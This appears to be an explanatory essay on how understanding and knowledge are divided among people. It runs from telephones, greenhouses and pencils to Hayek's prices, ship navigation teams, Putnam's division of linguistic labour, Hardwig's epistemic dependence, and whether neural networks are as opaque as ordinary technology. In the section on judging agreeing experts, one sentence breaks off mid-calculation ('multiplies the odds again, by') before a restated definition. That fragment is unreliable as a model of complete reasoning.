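# Distributed expertise and systems that no individual understands

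## Three senses in which no one understands a system

Many specialists work on a telephone network, a computer or a car, and none of them understands the whole. Philosophers, economists and engineers have long studied how knowledge is divided among people, and the subject has come up again with artificial intelligence. Engineers who build neural networks often admit that they do not understand what goes on inside them, and a common reply is that nobody fully understands ordinary technology either. Whether that reply is sound depends on what "nobody understands it" means, and it can mean at least three things.

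Louis Bucciarelli, an engineering professor at MIT, encountered the ambiguity at a conference on technological literacy. A sociologist there reported that fewer than 20 percent of people know how their telephone works, and concluded that the United States was a nation of technological illiterates. Bucciarelli began to worry about whether he himself knew. He could dial a number, and he could picture a diaphragm vibrating with the speaker's voice and driving a coil through a magnetic field. But he questioned whether the sociologist knew how the network picks a route for a long-distance call, how it suppresses echo, how rival companies share the same lines, or what repair crews do at the top of a pole, and whether anyone knows how their telephone works. Bucciarelli tells the story in his book *Designing Engineers* (1994), and the software engineer Lorin Hochstein quotes the passage in Surfing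 Complexity's *active knowledge* (2023).

Newberry (2007), in *Engineers and Technological Literacy*, reports that Bucciarelli found he understood the telephone quite well in some of these senses, less well in others, and hardly at all in the rest. Bucciarelli was fairly confident that no single person knows how all the ingredients of the system work together.

### Using, knowing facts, predicting, understanding

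Knowing how a telephone works can mean any of four different abilities. One is being able to use it. Designers try to make this possible without the other three, and Newberry observes that people who call a product easy to understand usually mean that it is easy to get it to do what they want. Theoretical knowledge doesn't guarantee practical skill either. Newberry, a mechanical engineer, can explain in theoretical detail how most of the systems in a car work, but he puts blind faith in the mechanic when his own car breaks down.

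Knowing facts about a thing is different again, because a person can learn them one at a time. Someone may know that a telephone contains a diaphragm and that some calls go by satellite, but have no idea why either matters. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person can know that it is raining just by opening their eyes, while knowing very little about why it is raining or what rain consists of.

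Predicting something is also not enough for understanding it. When overseas calls went by satellite, a frequent caller could predict a lag in the conversation without knowing that the signal was travelling to orbit and back. Someone who understood the lag could also say that it would shrink if the company moved the call to an undersea cable, and that a better handset would make no difference. From here on, understanding something means grasping how its elements depend on one another well enough to say what would happen if one of them changed. Understanding comes in degrees, since a person can grasp more or fewer of these dependences, and get them more or less right.

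Bucciarelli himself ended up with a looser standard, deciding that the knowledge that matters is "knowing how to do something with the telephone". Surfing Complexity endorses this standard, comparing it to the idea that brains get by on simple models that leave out most of the detail. It is a sensible account of what most people want from their telephones, but it changes the question. Nearly everyone knows how a telephone works by this standard, which leaves open whether anyone understands why the calls get through.

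### Three parts and three people

A hypothetical greenhouse has a thermostat, a heater and a roof vent. The thermostat switches the heater on when the air falls below 20 degrees and off when it reaches 22. After switching off, the heater stays hot enough to warm the air by another three degrees. The vent opens at 24 degrees and stays open for fifteen minutes. Ana installed the thermostat, Ben the heater and Chloe the vent. Each understands their own device completely but knows nothing about the other two.

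| | Thermostat | Heater | Vent | How the three work together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | no | no | no |
| Ben | no | yes | no | no |
| Chloe | no | no | yes | no |

Write U(x, p) for "person x understands part p". Two claims about the greenhouse then sound alike and differ only in the order of "every" and "some":

- For every part, there is someone who understands it: ∀p ∃x U(x, p).
- There is someone who understands every part: ∃x ∀p U(x, p).

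In the table, the first claim is true because each of the three device columns has a "yes". The second is false because no row has a "yes" under all three devices. The second claim entails the first, since a person who understood everything would be an expert on every part, but the first does not entail the second. The sentence "someone understands every part" can mean either claim, which makes it easy to switch between them without noticing.

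On a cold night, the heater warms the air to 22 degrees and the thermostat switches it off. The leftover heat carries the air past 24, so the vent opens and lets in cold air for a quarter of an hour. By the time it shuts, the greenhouse is below 20 degrees and the heater comes on again. This cycle repeats until morning. Each device works as its installer would describe, but none of the three installers can explain why the fuel bill is so high.

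So even if every part has an expert, or one person is an expert in all the parts, there may be no one who understands how they combine. Suppose Dev has serviced all three devices, each in a different building, and understands each as well as its installer does. He may never have considered what a heater's leftover heat does to a roof vent, even though he knows enough to work it out.

Someone who had worked it out could say what would happen if the vent opened at 27 degrees instead of 24. The leftover heat would warm the air to about 25, the vent would stay shut, and the heater would stay off until the greenhouse cooled through the glass. That person need not know what is inside any of the three boxes, as long as the instruction leaflets gave the temperatures and timings. Engineers rely on this when they divide a design into modules, which are parts that others can use by knowing their stated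 inputs and outputs.

### Divided, missing and unattainable understanding

"No one understands the system" can now mean three different things. The labels below are shorthand coined here and are not standard terms.

- *Divided understanding*: for every part of the system, and every join between parts, there is someone who understands it, but no one understands them all.
- *Missing understanding*: there is some part of the system, or some way in which its parts combine, that no one at present understands.
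- *Unattainable understanding*: there is some part of the system, or some way in which its parts combine, that no person or group could understand.

A "join" here means anything that happens because parts work together, so the loop through all three devices counts as one. On that first cold night, understanding of the greenhouse is missing. It becomes divided on the morning somebody works out the loop, even if they never learn how the thermostat senses heat.

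Whether understanding is missing can change over time, because people lose understanding as well as gain it. A commenter on Surfing Complexity's *Nobody knows how the whole system works* (2026) describes working in 1977 at BNR, a Canadian telecommunications laboratory, on a team building its first all-digital telephone switch. The programmers hoped to fit a century of analogue telephone engineering into a few tidy layers of software, and failed. One of the machines they had to connect was a switchboard from 1894. The laboratory lent them a veteran engineer called George. All day they went to his office to describe some sequence of signals between two old pieces of equipment and ask what happened next, and George would think, or look in one of his binders, and tell them. This was divided understanding, but a retirement and a lost binder could have turned some of it into missing understanding.

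The claim that understanding is unattainable is much stronger, and is close to what philosophers call essential epistemic opacity. Even a long record of failure doesn't establish it, because people may still succeed later. The claim needs a reason why they could not, such as a limit on what people can observe or how much they can take in, even when they work together. No such limit applies to the greenhouse, which someone could come to understand with a thermometer and a free evening.

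### The argument from ordinary technology

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, its weights. The program turns its input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into numbers. Its first layer multiplies these by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to each sum (a common one replaces anything below zero with zero), and passes the results to another layer that does much the same. No programmer chooses the weights. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them. The program runs on examples, a formula measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the error. The program makes those changes and repeats the process an enormous number of times. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of weights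 or more and learn mostly by predicting the next piece of a text.

Engineers wrote the training procedure for these systems, and anyone who has the weights can look up each one and redo any step of the arithmetic. But someone can know every weight without knowing what any given one contributes, or which changes to the weights would alter which behaviour and why. Interpretability researchers try to find that out by studying what happens inside a trained network.

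The reply from ordinary technology then runs as follows:

1. No individual understands the whole of a computer or a car.
2. This does not make computers and cars mysterious.
3. Neural networks are in the same position.
4. So neural networks are not mysterious either.

The first premise is Bucciarelli's conclusion applied to other machines, and few engineers would dispute it. A well-known passage from a 1917 lecture by the sociologist Max Weber, excerpted as *The Disenchantment of Modern Life* (2006), supports the second. Weber remarks that a man on a streetcar has no idea what makes it move unless he is a physicist. He does not need to know, since he can count on how it behaves. Weber did not think that this left the passenger surrounded by mysteries. In the passage that Ethika Politika (2017) quotes, he explains that modern people know, or at least believe, that they could find out how such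 things work whenever they wanted to.

That reason creates a problem for the third premise. The streetcar is no mystery, even to a passenger who does not understand it, because he could ask somebody who does. The second premise is plausible because understanding of streetcars, computers and cars is divided among people. If "the same position" means only that no individual understands the whole, the third premise is true, but the same is true of the greenhouse on the night when nobody can explain the fuel bill, and the conclusion does not follow. If it means that somebody understands each part and each connection between parts, the conclusion does follow, but the premise is then a substantial claim about what people know of neural networks, which examples about telephones cannot establish.

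Some writers reject the third premise outright. In *The ghost in the machine* (Seth's Blog, 2025), the marketing writer Seth Godin imagines someone explaining that a stoplight changes because it "knows" there is a gap in the traffic. The stoplight knows nothing, and professionals can explain how it works "all the way down". But no expert, he says, can tell you exactly what a large language model will do next. That is a point about prediction rather than understanding. A person who fully understood the greenhouse might still be unable to say when the heater will next come on without knowing tonight's temperature. Godin may well be right that language models differ from stoplights, but the lack of exact forecasts doesn't show it.

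### Hochstein and Isham

An exchange between programmers in early 2026, which grew out of a LinkedIn argument about letting AI systems write software, comes closer to the real disagreement. Simon Wardley had warned against building things without understanding how they work. Adam Jacob thought the new tools were too useful to give up. Bruce Perens believed that what Wardley feared had in a sense already happened, since many developers have badly mistaken ideas of the processors and operating systems their programs run on.

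Hochstein, writing on Surfing Complexity on 8 February, thought that all of them, and Bucciarelli too, were right in their own ways. His example is the stock interview question of what happens when you type a web address into a browser and press Enter. A good candidate can talk about internet protocols but may not be able to explain how the operating system registers the keystroke, how the laptop's Wi-Fi encodes the signal, or how the transistors in the chip carry out logic. Brendan Gregg, Hochstein's former colleague at Netflix, used to keep asking deeper questions until candidates ran out of answers, to see whether they would admit it or bluff. Hochstein concludes that knowledge of complex technology "will always be partial, at best". He grants that AI will make this worse, but says people have lived with it for a long time.

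Tristan Isham's objection was that, with the older technology, at least somebody knew each part.

Hochstein denies that any one person understands every part of a system, while Isham claims that each part was understood by someone. These claims are compatible, and both are probably true, or nearly so, of the same telephone network. Hochstein and Isham disagree about which fact matters when something new comes along. Isham has the stronger position, because older systems weren't mysterious as long as someone understood each part.

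Wardley makes a similar case in the comments on Surfing Complexity. An executive who never looks at code relies on a chain of people who do, from the senior developers who review the juniors' work to outside vendors, and somewhere in that chain comprehension exists or is "at least notionally recoverable". Developers have always delegated work to libraries and compilers, but he worries that they have begun to delegate comprehension as well. Another commenter sees little new in this, arguing that relying on what an AI system produces is hardly different from being a user of anything else, so long as the result is good enough. That argument has some merit as a defence of using the code, but it doesn't address Wardley's concern about whether anybody is left who could explain the code when it fails.

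Wardley's wording also partly supports Hochstein, because "notionally recoverable" is weaker than "understood". He admits that many organisations struggle to recover an understanding of their old software. So Isham's claim is probably a little too simple for ordinary technology in practice. Some old programs still run after everyone who understood them has left, and no one understands them until somebody studies them.

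However, the exchange was about code that AI systems write, which is still in a language that programmers can read. The weights of a neural network are a harder case for the third premise. A company that has lost its experts on an old program can hire someone to read the code and recover what its programmers once knew. No one ever knew what the individual weights were for, so interpretability researchers have to discover this for the first time.

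## Knowledge dispersed across a society

Economists were arguing about knowledge that no single person holds long before programmers were. They disagreed over whether a central planning board with enough experts and statistics could run an economy as well as competing firms do. Friedrich Hayek, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), thought that such a board would always lack most of what it needed to know. Later writers found other things dispersed among people in a similar way, including the skills for making a pencil, the steps of a calculation aboard a ship, and the ability to recognise gold. These cases differ, because in some of them a person understands the whole and in others perhaps nobody does.

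### Prices and the shortage of tin

Hayek was writing about knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as that a machine is standing idle, a steamer is about to sail half empty, or a warehouse has stock to spare. He granted that a well-chosen body of experts might have the best command of general scientific knowledge, but they would lack these particular facts. The facts change from day to day, and often only one or two people know them. Statistics leave them out, because a statistician who adds up a country's stock of some material has to ignore where each batch is and how it differs from the others. So Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot". But that man can't decide on local facts alone, because how much of a material he ought to use depends on how badly people elsewhere want it.

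Prices let people adjust to a shortage without knowing its cause. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer, either because somebody has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has gone. The few people who know about the change directly move tin to where it now earns most. This leaves a gap elsewhere, which others notice and fill from other sources. As the price rises, a canner who has heard nothing about the change starts to use less tin. Some canners turn to substitutes, which then become scarcer too, so the users of those substitutes also economise, as do the makers of anything that contains them. Tens of thousands of people end up conserving the scarce materials, though perhaps only a handful know why they became scarce.

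Hayek thought it very significant that the canner need not know which of the two causes was at work. That is true when the canner is deciding how much tin to buy this week, but less clearly so when he is deciding whether to refit his factory for glass jars, since he would then want to know whether a closed mine will reopen. Hayek conceded that the adjustments are probably never perfect, and that prices work less well when they are rigid.

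The canner responds correctly to the shortage without understanding it. He can't say what would happen to the price if the new use for tin became less popular, because he doesn't know about the new use. An economist can explain in general how prices spread the effects of a shortage through an economy, but tracing this particular shortage through every substitute, and every substitute for a substitute, is a much bigger job that quite possibly no one ever does. Hayek thought that people had come upon the price system by accident and learned to use it "without understanding it".

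### A pencil and a toaster

In *I, Pencil* (1958), Leonard Read, who founded the Foundation for Economic Education, applied the same idea to making a cheap object. He wrote the essay as the autobiography of a pencil, which claims that no single person on earth knows how to make it. The cedar comes from California and Oregon, and a mill cuts it into slats less than a quarter of an inch thick. The "lead" is graphite from Ceylon mixed with clay from Mississippi, which the factory bakes at 1,850 degrees Fahrenheit. In the eraser, a product of rapeseed oil and sulphur chloride does the rubbing. Read says that the know-how is dispersed, and that even the president of the pencil company contributes only a tiny bit of it.

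How surprising it is that nobody knows how to make a pencil depends on where the making begins. Read counts the people who grew the loggers' coffee and the lighthouse keepers who guided the graphite ships among a pencil's makers. He expected readers to call this extreme, but stood by it. By that standard, nobody knows how to make a wooden spoon either, since somebody had to mine the ore for the knife. If the making begins when slats, graphite and clay arrive at the factory, an experienced engineer there might well know how to do every step.

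The Marginalian (2015) connects the essay with a project half a century later, in which Thomas Thwaites set out to make a toaster from scratch to show how much people depend on one another's work. A toaster is a good choice because many people understand how it works. They can explain that a current heats a wire and a timer releases the bread, and can say what would happen if the timer ran for twice as long. Hardly any of them could turn ore into steel for the frame, and knowing about toasters wouldn't help them do it. So people's inability to make a toaster or a pencil alone is a poor reason to think that no one understands it.

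Read nevertheless has the pencil call itself "a mystery", meaning that no master mind directs the miners, loggers and chemists, many of whom have no interest in pencils. He concludes that governments should leave people's creative energies alone. That doesn't follow from know-how being dispersed, because people can combine what they know under orders as well as through a market. Read's own example of the post shows this. He says that no individual knows enough to deliver a nation's mail, yet a government post office, which he thought charged too much, was delivering it.

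### Finding a ship's position

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied navigation on the bridges of US Navy ships, treating the whole navigation team as a system that computes. He argued that a group can have abilities that no one could predict from knowing each member individually. One person usually navigates alone on the open sea, but a team takes over near a port, where the ship has little room to manoeuvre and the work can be too much for one person.

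Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, describe how a team of up to ten people took a helicopter carrier through San Diego harbour. They repeated the following steps about every three minutes:

1. Two observers, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks between them and read the compass bearing of each off a scale.
2. They report the bearings over an intercom to a recorder, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud.
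3. A plotter draws each bearing as a line on the chart. The ship is where the lines cross.
4. Meanwhile another sailor measures the depth of the water, as a further check.

Two lines of bearing are enough to fix a ship's position, and a third exposes mistakes. In practice the three lines form a small triangle, and one bad bearing makes it larger. If an observer misreads the bearing of a lighthouse two miles away by three degrees, the line shifts by about a tenth of a mile. He may not notice, because he can treat the bearing as just three digits on a scale. The plotter has to turn the digits back into a direction, so he sees that something is wrong. In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins found that the teams they watched made errors at a surprisingly high rate but caught and corrected virtually all of them.

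The work of the calculation is dispersed here, and so is awareness of it, because nobody on the bridge can follow everything that happens in those three minutes. Understanding is much less dispersed. Seifert and Hutchins report that novices start with the simplest jobs, which involve gathering data, and move on to processing it. A plotter has therefore usually been an observer and knows how observers go wrong. The senior navigator may understand every job on the team, and could say what would follow if somebody sighted the wrong lighthouse, even though he couldn't do all the jobs at once. In the tin market, there may be nobody who understands every job.

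### Gold, elms and water

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that people can also cooperate in using a word, with only some of them able to tell what it applies to. Most people who wear gold rings could not tell gold from a good imitation. According to Putnam, they still mean gold when they say "gold" because others in their community can test for it and they can consult those people when in doubt. He called this the division of linguistic labour.

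Putnam wrote that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and that his ideas of the two trees were the same. But if he had pointed to a beech and called it an elm, he would have been wrong. That is hard to explain if "elm", when he said it, meant only what he had in mind. He also imagined a distant planet where people speak English but have swapped the words "aluminium" and "molybdenum", and make their pans out of molybdenum. He supposed that only an expert could tell the two metals apart. An ordinary speaker there and one on Earth could then have the same thoughts about their "aluminium" pans and still be talking about different metals.

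Some philosophers reject the idea that experts help to fix what an ordinary speaker means. They hold that the speaker's own understanding of a word does this, even if he needs an expert to find out whether his ring qualifies. Both sides can agree that few people know how to test for gold. (What someone comes to know by taking the expert's word for it is a further question.)

Water is a stranger case because for a long time there was no expert to consult. Putnam held that "water" already referred to H₂O in 1750, when no chemist could have distinguished water from a different liquid that looked and tasted the same. People used the word successfully even though nobody knew what made something water.

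### Distributed and common knowledge

We naturally say that a community knows how to test for gold even though most of its members don't. Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, precisely defines one kind of group knowledge. A group has *distributed knowledge* of a proposition when the proposition follows from its members' combined knowledge.

Suppose that Ann, a harbour clerk, knows that a ship carrying tin has sunk. Call this p. Bob, the storekeeper at a cannery, hasn't heard the news, but he knows that if the ship has sunk, the cannery will run out of tin by Friday. Call the running out q, so that Bob knows that p implies q. Neither of them knows q. There are four possible situations, and what each person knows rules some of them out:

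| Situation | Possible, as far as Ann knows | Possible, as far as Bob knows |
|---|---|---|
| Ship sunk, tin runs out | yes | yes |
| Ship sunk, tin lasts | yes | no |
| Ship safe, tin runs out | no | yes |
| Ship safe, tin lasts | no | yes |

In the standard definition, a person knows a proposition if it is true in every situation that is possible as far as they know. Ann does not know q because she cannot rule out the second row, where q is false, and Bob does not know it because he cannot rule out the fourth. If A is the set of situations that are possible as far as Ann knows, and B is Bob's set, then they have distributed knowledge of whatever is true throughout the overlap, A ∩ B. Only the first row is in both sets, and the tin runs out in that row, so they have distributed knowledge of q.

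*Field Knowledge as a Dual to Distributed Knowledge* (2024) describes distributed knowledge as what two people would know after full communication. This description is helpful but doesn't quite match the definition. Suppose Bob learns that the tin will run out and knows that Ann has no idea. Then "the tin will run out and Ann doesn't know it" follows from what they know between them. But they could never come to share that knowledge by talking, because the statement becomes false as soon as Bob tells Ann.

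*Common knowledge* is far more demanding. Everyone in the group must know the proposition, everyone must know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If Ann and Bob each read about the shipwreck at home, they both know about it, but each may not know that the other does. If the harbour master announces it to them in the same room, it becomes common knowledge, or as close to it as people get. All common knowledge is also distributed knowledge, but distributed knowledge need not be common knowledge.

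Distributed knowledge requires so little that Ann and Bob can have it without ever meeting, and the cannery may still run short on Friday. Hayek raised a similar objection to the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who had argued that by valuing finished goods, consumers also value the means of producing them. Hayek replied that one can speak of implication only between propositions present to a single mind. This is too strong as a claim about logic, since q follows from p and "p implies q" regardless of who knows them. But he was right that the existence of an answer doesn't explain how people who each know only part of it come to act on it.

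The three installers of the greenhouse in the previous section also had distributed knowledge that the heater's leftover heat would open the vent, though none of them had put the pieces together. Standard epistemic logic leaves out the reasoning needed to do so, because it assumes that people know everything that follows from what they know. Under that assumption, Dev, who had serviced all three devices, would count as knowing that the vent would open even though he had never thought about it.

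### Coordination without understanding

People can also arrive at a good arrangement before any of them has worked it out. *Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a large ship that lost an important piece of navigational equipment in a breakdown while entering a harbour. After a rather chaotic search for a new way of working, its navigation team settled into a stable one that looked in retrospect as if a good designer had planned it. Hutchins argues that this solution was in place before any of the participants had discovered it. The team did think some of it through, but the new division of the mental work came about largely because each person adjusted to whatever seemed to need doing in front of him.

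He credits the discovery to the organisation itself. Whether a group can understand something that none of its members understands is a difficult question, but this episode can be explained without assuming that it can. Each sailor only had to respond sensibly to the demands that reached him, as the canner responds to the price of tin. So when many people coordinate successfully, that is not evidence that any person or group understands how they do it.

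That limits how far dispersed knowledge supports the argument from ordinary technology. Pencils and toasters support the claim that a thing need not be mysterious just because no individual could make it alone, since some people understand how each works. Markets are a better example of something people have long relied on without anyone following everything that happens in them. But anyone who compares neural networks to markets for that reason concedes that some of the understanding may be missing, and can no longer argue that networks are unmysterious because somebody understands each part.

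## Knowing through other people

Someone who hears from a jeweller that their ring is gold has a reason to believe it, even though they haven't tested the ring and may not know how such a test works. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig noticed that most of his own beliefs were like this. He believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because of its carburettor, but he had no evidence for either. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one such belief, but not for all of them. He wanted to know what kind of reason another person's word provides, and whether it is good enough for knowledge.

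### Good reasons without evidence

Hardwig's argument concerns an expert A, a layperson B and some proposition p.

1. A has done the necessary research and has good evidence that p. B has none.
2. B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe that p.
3. So B has good reasons to believe that p, without having evidence for it.
4. This holds even if B could never do the research, judge A's evidence or understand it.
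5. So B ought to defer to A about p.

In the surprising third step, Hardwig denied that B's reasons are evidence for p. They are reasons about A, such as A's training and years of work, and he argued that the case for p gets no stronger when B finds out that A has evidence. This argument isn't quite decisive. If evidence is whatever ought to make a person more confident, then the jeweller's word is evidence that the ring is gold, though nobody should add it to the jeweller's test as further evidence. Hardwig foresaw this objection and replied in a footnote that most of his paper needs only the weaker claim that B's reasons depend on A's, which is hard to deny.

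To support the fourth step, Hardwig mentioned his own losing struggle with freshman calculus. He suspected he would never be able to follow the evidence for relativity, but he thought it rational to believe the theory anyway. Otherwise, people would become less rational as their culture discovered more.

Hardwig meant the last step as advice not to think for oneself. A patient who asks other doctors whether a cardiologist is any good is only relying on more doctors. The patient can also raise an objection, but only cardiologists can tell whether it is a good one. Hardwig allowed an exception for patients who have reason to think that an expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is protecting a colleague.

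He also insisted that a chain of people vouching for one another must end with someone who has the evidence. Weber's streetcar passenger, who was content because he could always ask, might ask the conductor, who had asked a mechanic, who had asked an engineer. This would give him good reasons as long as somebody along the line had studied the motor, and none otherwise. Likewise, an assurance that experts understand neural networks is only as reliable as the research behind it.

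### The charm experiment

Hardwig's main example was a 1983 physics paper, *Charm Photoproduction Cross Section at 20 GeV*, which has 99 authors. They were looking for "charmed" particles, which decay almost at once, so they fired a beam of high-energy light into a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid hydrogen in which electrically charged particles leave trails of bubbles. William Bugg, one of the 99, described the work to Hardwig. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and some 50 physicists spent roughly another 50 collecting data. The team then split into five groups in different places, looked through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events, and found 47 that involved charmed particles.

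Nobody could have done all this alone, and anyone who lived long enough to try would have ended up with an obsolete result. Bugg expected another group to have a considerably better technique within three years. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the article. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory in light of the result. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the equipment. The paper was an extreme case but not an isolated one. Of 42 articles on particle physics that the same journal published over three months in 1983, only five had a single author, and another five had more than 40.

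Hardwig described the pattern with letters. With jobs attached, it might look like this:

- A, who maintains the chamber, knows that it was working (m).
- B, a programmer, knows that the measurements were accurate (n).
- C knows that A knows that m, and knows that if m, then the trails in the photographs are real (o).
- D knows that B knows that n and that C knows that o, and knows that if n and o, then the experiment found charmed particles (p).
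- E knows that D knows that p.

Nobody on this list has all the evidence for p. D draws the conclusion, but has checked neither the chamber nor the measurements. In standard epistemic logic, D and E both still know that p. People can only know what is true, so "A knows that m" entails m. C knows that A knows that m, and the logic assumes that people know whatever follows from what they know, so C also knows that m, and therefore that o. By the same reasoning, D and E know that p. But the logic gets this result by leaving out evidence and understanding, the two things Hardwig was worried about.

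Hardwig thought it unattractive to say that nobody knows results like this one, since much of science would then not be knowledge. That left two options. Either D and E know that p "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding p, or only the community knows it, and its members may say "we know" but not "I know". Hardwig let the reader choose, but he suspected that people would find the second option easier to accept, because it keeps the old idea that a knower must have the evidence and understand what it knows.

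Whichever option is right, E relies on people E may never have met. In a second paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that trust in people's character is part of the foundation of knowledge. *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science* (Uygun Tunç, 2023) notes that Hardwig meant both epistemic and moral character. B must be competent and careful enough to test the measurements properly, and honest enough to report a failure. If B made the tests up, D's reasoning would be as good as before, but the conclusion would have no support. Uygun Tunç prefers to talk about justification instead of trust, because a collaboration can monitor its own work and catch mistakes. Monitoring helps, but somebody has to do it, and the others have to trust them.

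### Who knows the result?

In *Epistemic dependence and collective scientific knowledge*, de Ridder (2014) sides with the community, arguing that scientists depend on one another so strongly that justifying a scientific claim can require a collective. The charm experiment fits, since its justification included work on the chamber, the photographs and the analysis, and no one person did all of it. However, one person can own a house that needed thirty builders, and one of the 99 people needed to justify a result might still know it individually.

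Ronald Giere, a philosopher of science, described a cyclotron laboratory in Indiana as one cognitive system, much as Hutchins described the bridge of a ship. The accelerator, detectors, computers and staff gather the data together. The sociologist Karin Knorr-Cetina had said similar things about experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and concluded that the experiment itself knows. Giere thought this went too far. According to Uygun Tunç, he held that a system can perform a cognitive task without being an agent or having beliefs, and recommended impersonal phrases such as "This experiment has shown that…".

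Physicists already write impersonally. The abstract of the charm paper begins "Forty-seven charm events have been observed" and doesn't mention an observer. But this phrasing leaves out what happened when Bugg read the final figures and believed them. Giere accepted that individuals can know the final result in the ordinary sense, but Uygun Tunç complains that Giere never explained how they could when none of them was able to check the whole.

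Alexander Bird goes further than Giere towards attributing knowledge to a community. He thinks that what science knows depends on how a social system functions, and that a group can know something even if none of its members is in the corresponding state of mind. In his example, a physicist establishes that p, a mathematician who never speaks to her establishes that if p then q, and an assistant publishes q as arranged. Bird holds that the team knows that q, though nobody in it does. Ann and Bob at the cannery were in much the same position, but they had no one in the assistant's role. Uygun Tunç objects that it isn't clear what makes the two researchers a team, since nothing in the example would change if they were both dead. The 99 authors are certainly a team, since they divided the work on purpose and met to argue about the analysis after a few of them had drafted the article. But some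 of them presumably left that meeting believing the result, so it is doubtful that the group knew something that no member did.

Jennifer Lackey objects that if a group could know that p when none of its members does, it would still be irrational for the group to act on p, and publishing is an action. She also fears that such a view of group knowledge would allow moral and legal abuses. This is a strong objection to Bird's silent pair. It would also count against the charm paper if none of the 99 had been in a position to assert the result, since they should then not have sent it to a journal.

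Uygun Tunç's own answer is that groups produce scientific knowledge and individuals possess it. On this account, one of the 99 knows the charm result if four conditions hold:

1. The collaboration's way of gathering evidence is reliable.
2. The physicist can follow how the evidence supports the result.
3. The collaboration also has a reliable way of criticising its work, and the physicist can find out the outcome, or at least whether anyone discovered a serious fault.
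4. The physicist makes a significant contribution to that criticism.

A physicist who argued about the analysis at the meeting could meet all four. A technician who only looked after a camera might fail the second and have to take the result on the others' word. This is the most plausible answer for the charm paper, because Bugg can know the result without the collaboration having a mind of its own. Uygun Tunç denies that such knowledge is vicarious, but some of it seems to be. A physicist who hears that a committee found no fault in the software relies on the committee, just as D relied on B.

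### Colleagues who could check

The 99 authors did not all rely on one another to the same degree. In 2014, the philosopher Susann Wagenknecht distinguished two ways a scientist can depend on a colleague. The dependence is *opaque* if she lacks the expertise to do the colleague's part herself or to assess it in depth. It is *translucent* if she has the expertise but leaves the work to the colleague, perhaps for lack of time.

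Someone who had measured bubble trails for years would depend translucently on whoever measured the next batch of photographs, because he could remeasure a sample and see whether the numbers matched. He would probably depend opaquely on the engineers who had improved the accelerator. Opaque dependence requires far more trust in a colleague's character, since a careless or dishonest colleague is less likely to be caught. It can become translucent if one colleague learns the other's methods, but a patient's dependence on a cardiologist usually stays opaque because few patients ever learn cardiology.

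### Choosing between experts

Deferring to experts is no help when they disagree. Hardwig granted that a layperson who can't rank the experts must then suspend judgement, or else settle on a belief without a rational basis. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that a layperson could often do better, and listed five kinds of evidence for trusting one expert over another:

- the arguments that each of them gives
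- how many other experts agree with each
- what people who assess experts think of them, including their degrees and licences
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that in a serious dispute, it takes expertise to use any of these properly.

A layperson usually can't tell whether the premises of an expert's argument are true. But when two experts debate, she can notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman thought this could be a sign of greater expertise. He admitted that a polished debater can give the same impression. Levy thinks that well-prepared debaters will outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters.

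Counting heads is more complicated than it looks. Suppose a doctor, X, says that a patient has a certain disease, and that X says this of 80 percent of the patients who have it and 20 percent of those who don't. X's diagnosis then multiplies the odds of disease by 80/20, or 4. If a second doctor, Y, agrees, Goldman's calculation multiplies the odds again, by

When X says that a patient has a disease and Y agrees, the strength of the evidence Y adds is the probability that Y would agree with X if the patient has the disease, divided by the probability that Y would agree with X if the patient doesn't.

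The value of Y's agreement therefore depends on how Y came to agree. The figures below are invented and start from even odds of disease.

| Y's method | Y agrees if X is right | Y agrees if X is wrong | Combined odds | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs separate tests | 80% | 20% | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Reviews X's tests | 90% | 60% | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Always agrees with X | 100% | 100% | 4 to 1 | 80% |

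In the last row, the second opinion adds nothing to the first. Similarly, the ninety-nine names on the charm paper are stronger evidence than one name only to the extent that some of the authors would have been less likely to sign if the result had been wrong.

Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that opinions which aren't independent are always worthless in this way. One reason to agree with him is that people choose whom to follow. If a hundred doctors have separately decided to send their hardest cases to X, that is a reason to trust X, even if they all repeat whatever X tells them. Levy raises a different difficulty. He argues that scientists have to rely on one another, and that only someone who knows a field well can tell when they rely on one another too much. People who reject the consensus on climate change often attribute that consensus to groupthink, and a layperson can't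 check whether they are right.

Judging experts by their credentials or motives raises similar problems. Levy points out that campaigners against climate science could enlist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Knowing who sponsored a study is useful. Goldman cites research on studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. But climate sceptics accuse climate scientists of chasing grants, and Levy doubts that a layperson can weigh one side's incentives against the other's.

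Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence, because anybody may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to see for themselves. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must have some special way of finding out. Levy allows that track records are sometimes useful, but thinks they have limits. If a car's new brake pads work well, the mechanic is evidently good at fitting them, but the old ones may not have needed replacing. A good track record doesn't prove understanding either, since a healer might reliably relieve headaches with willow bark without knowing why it works.

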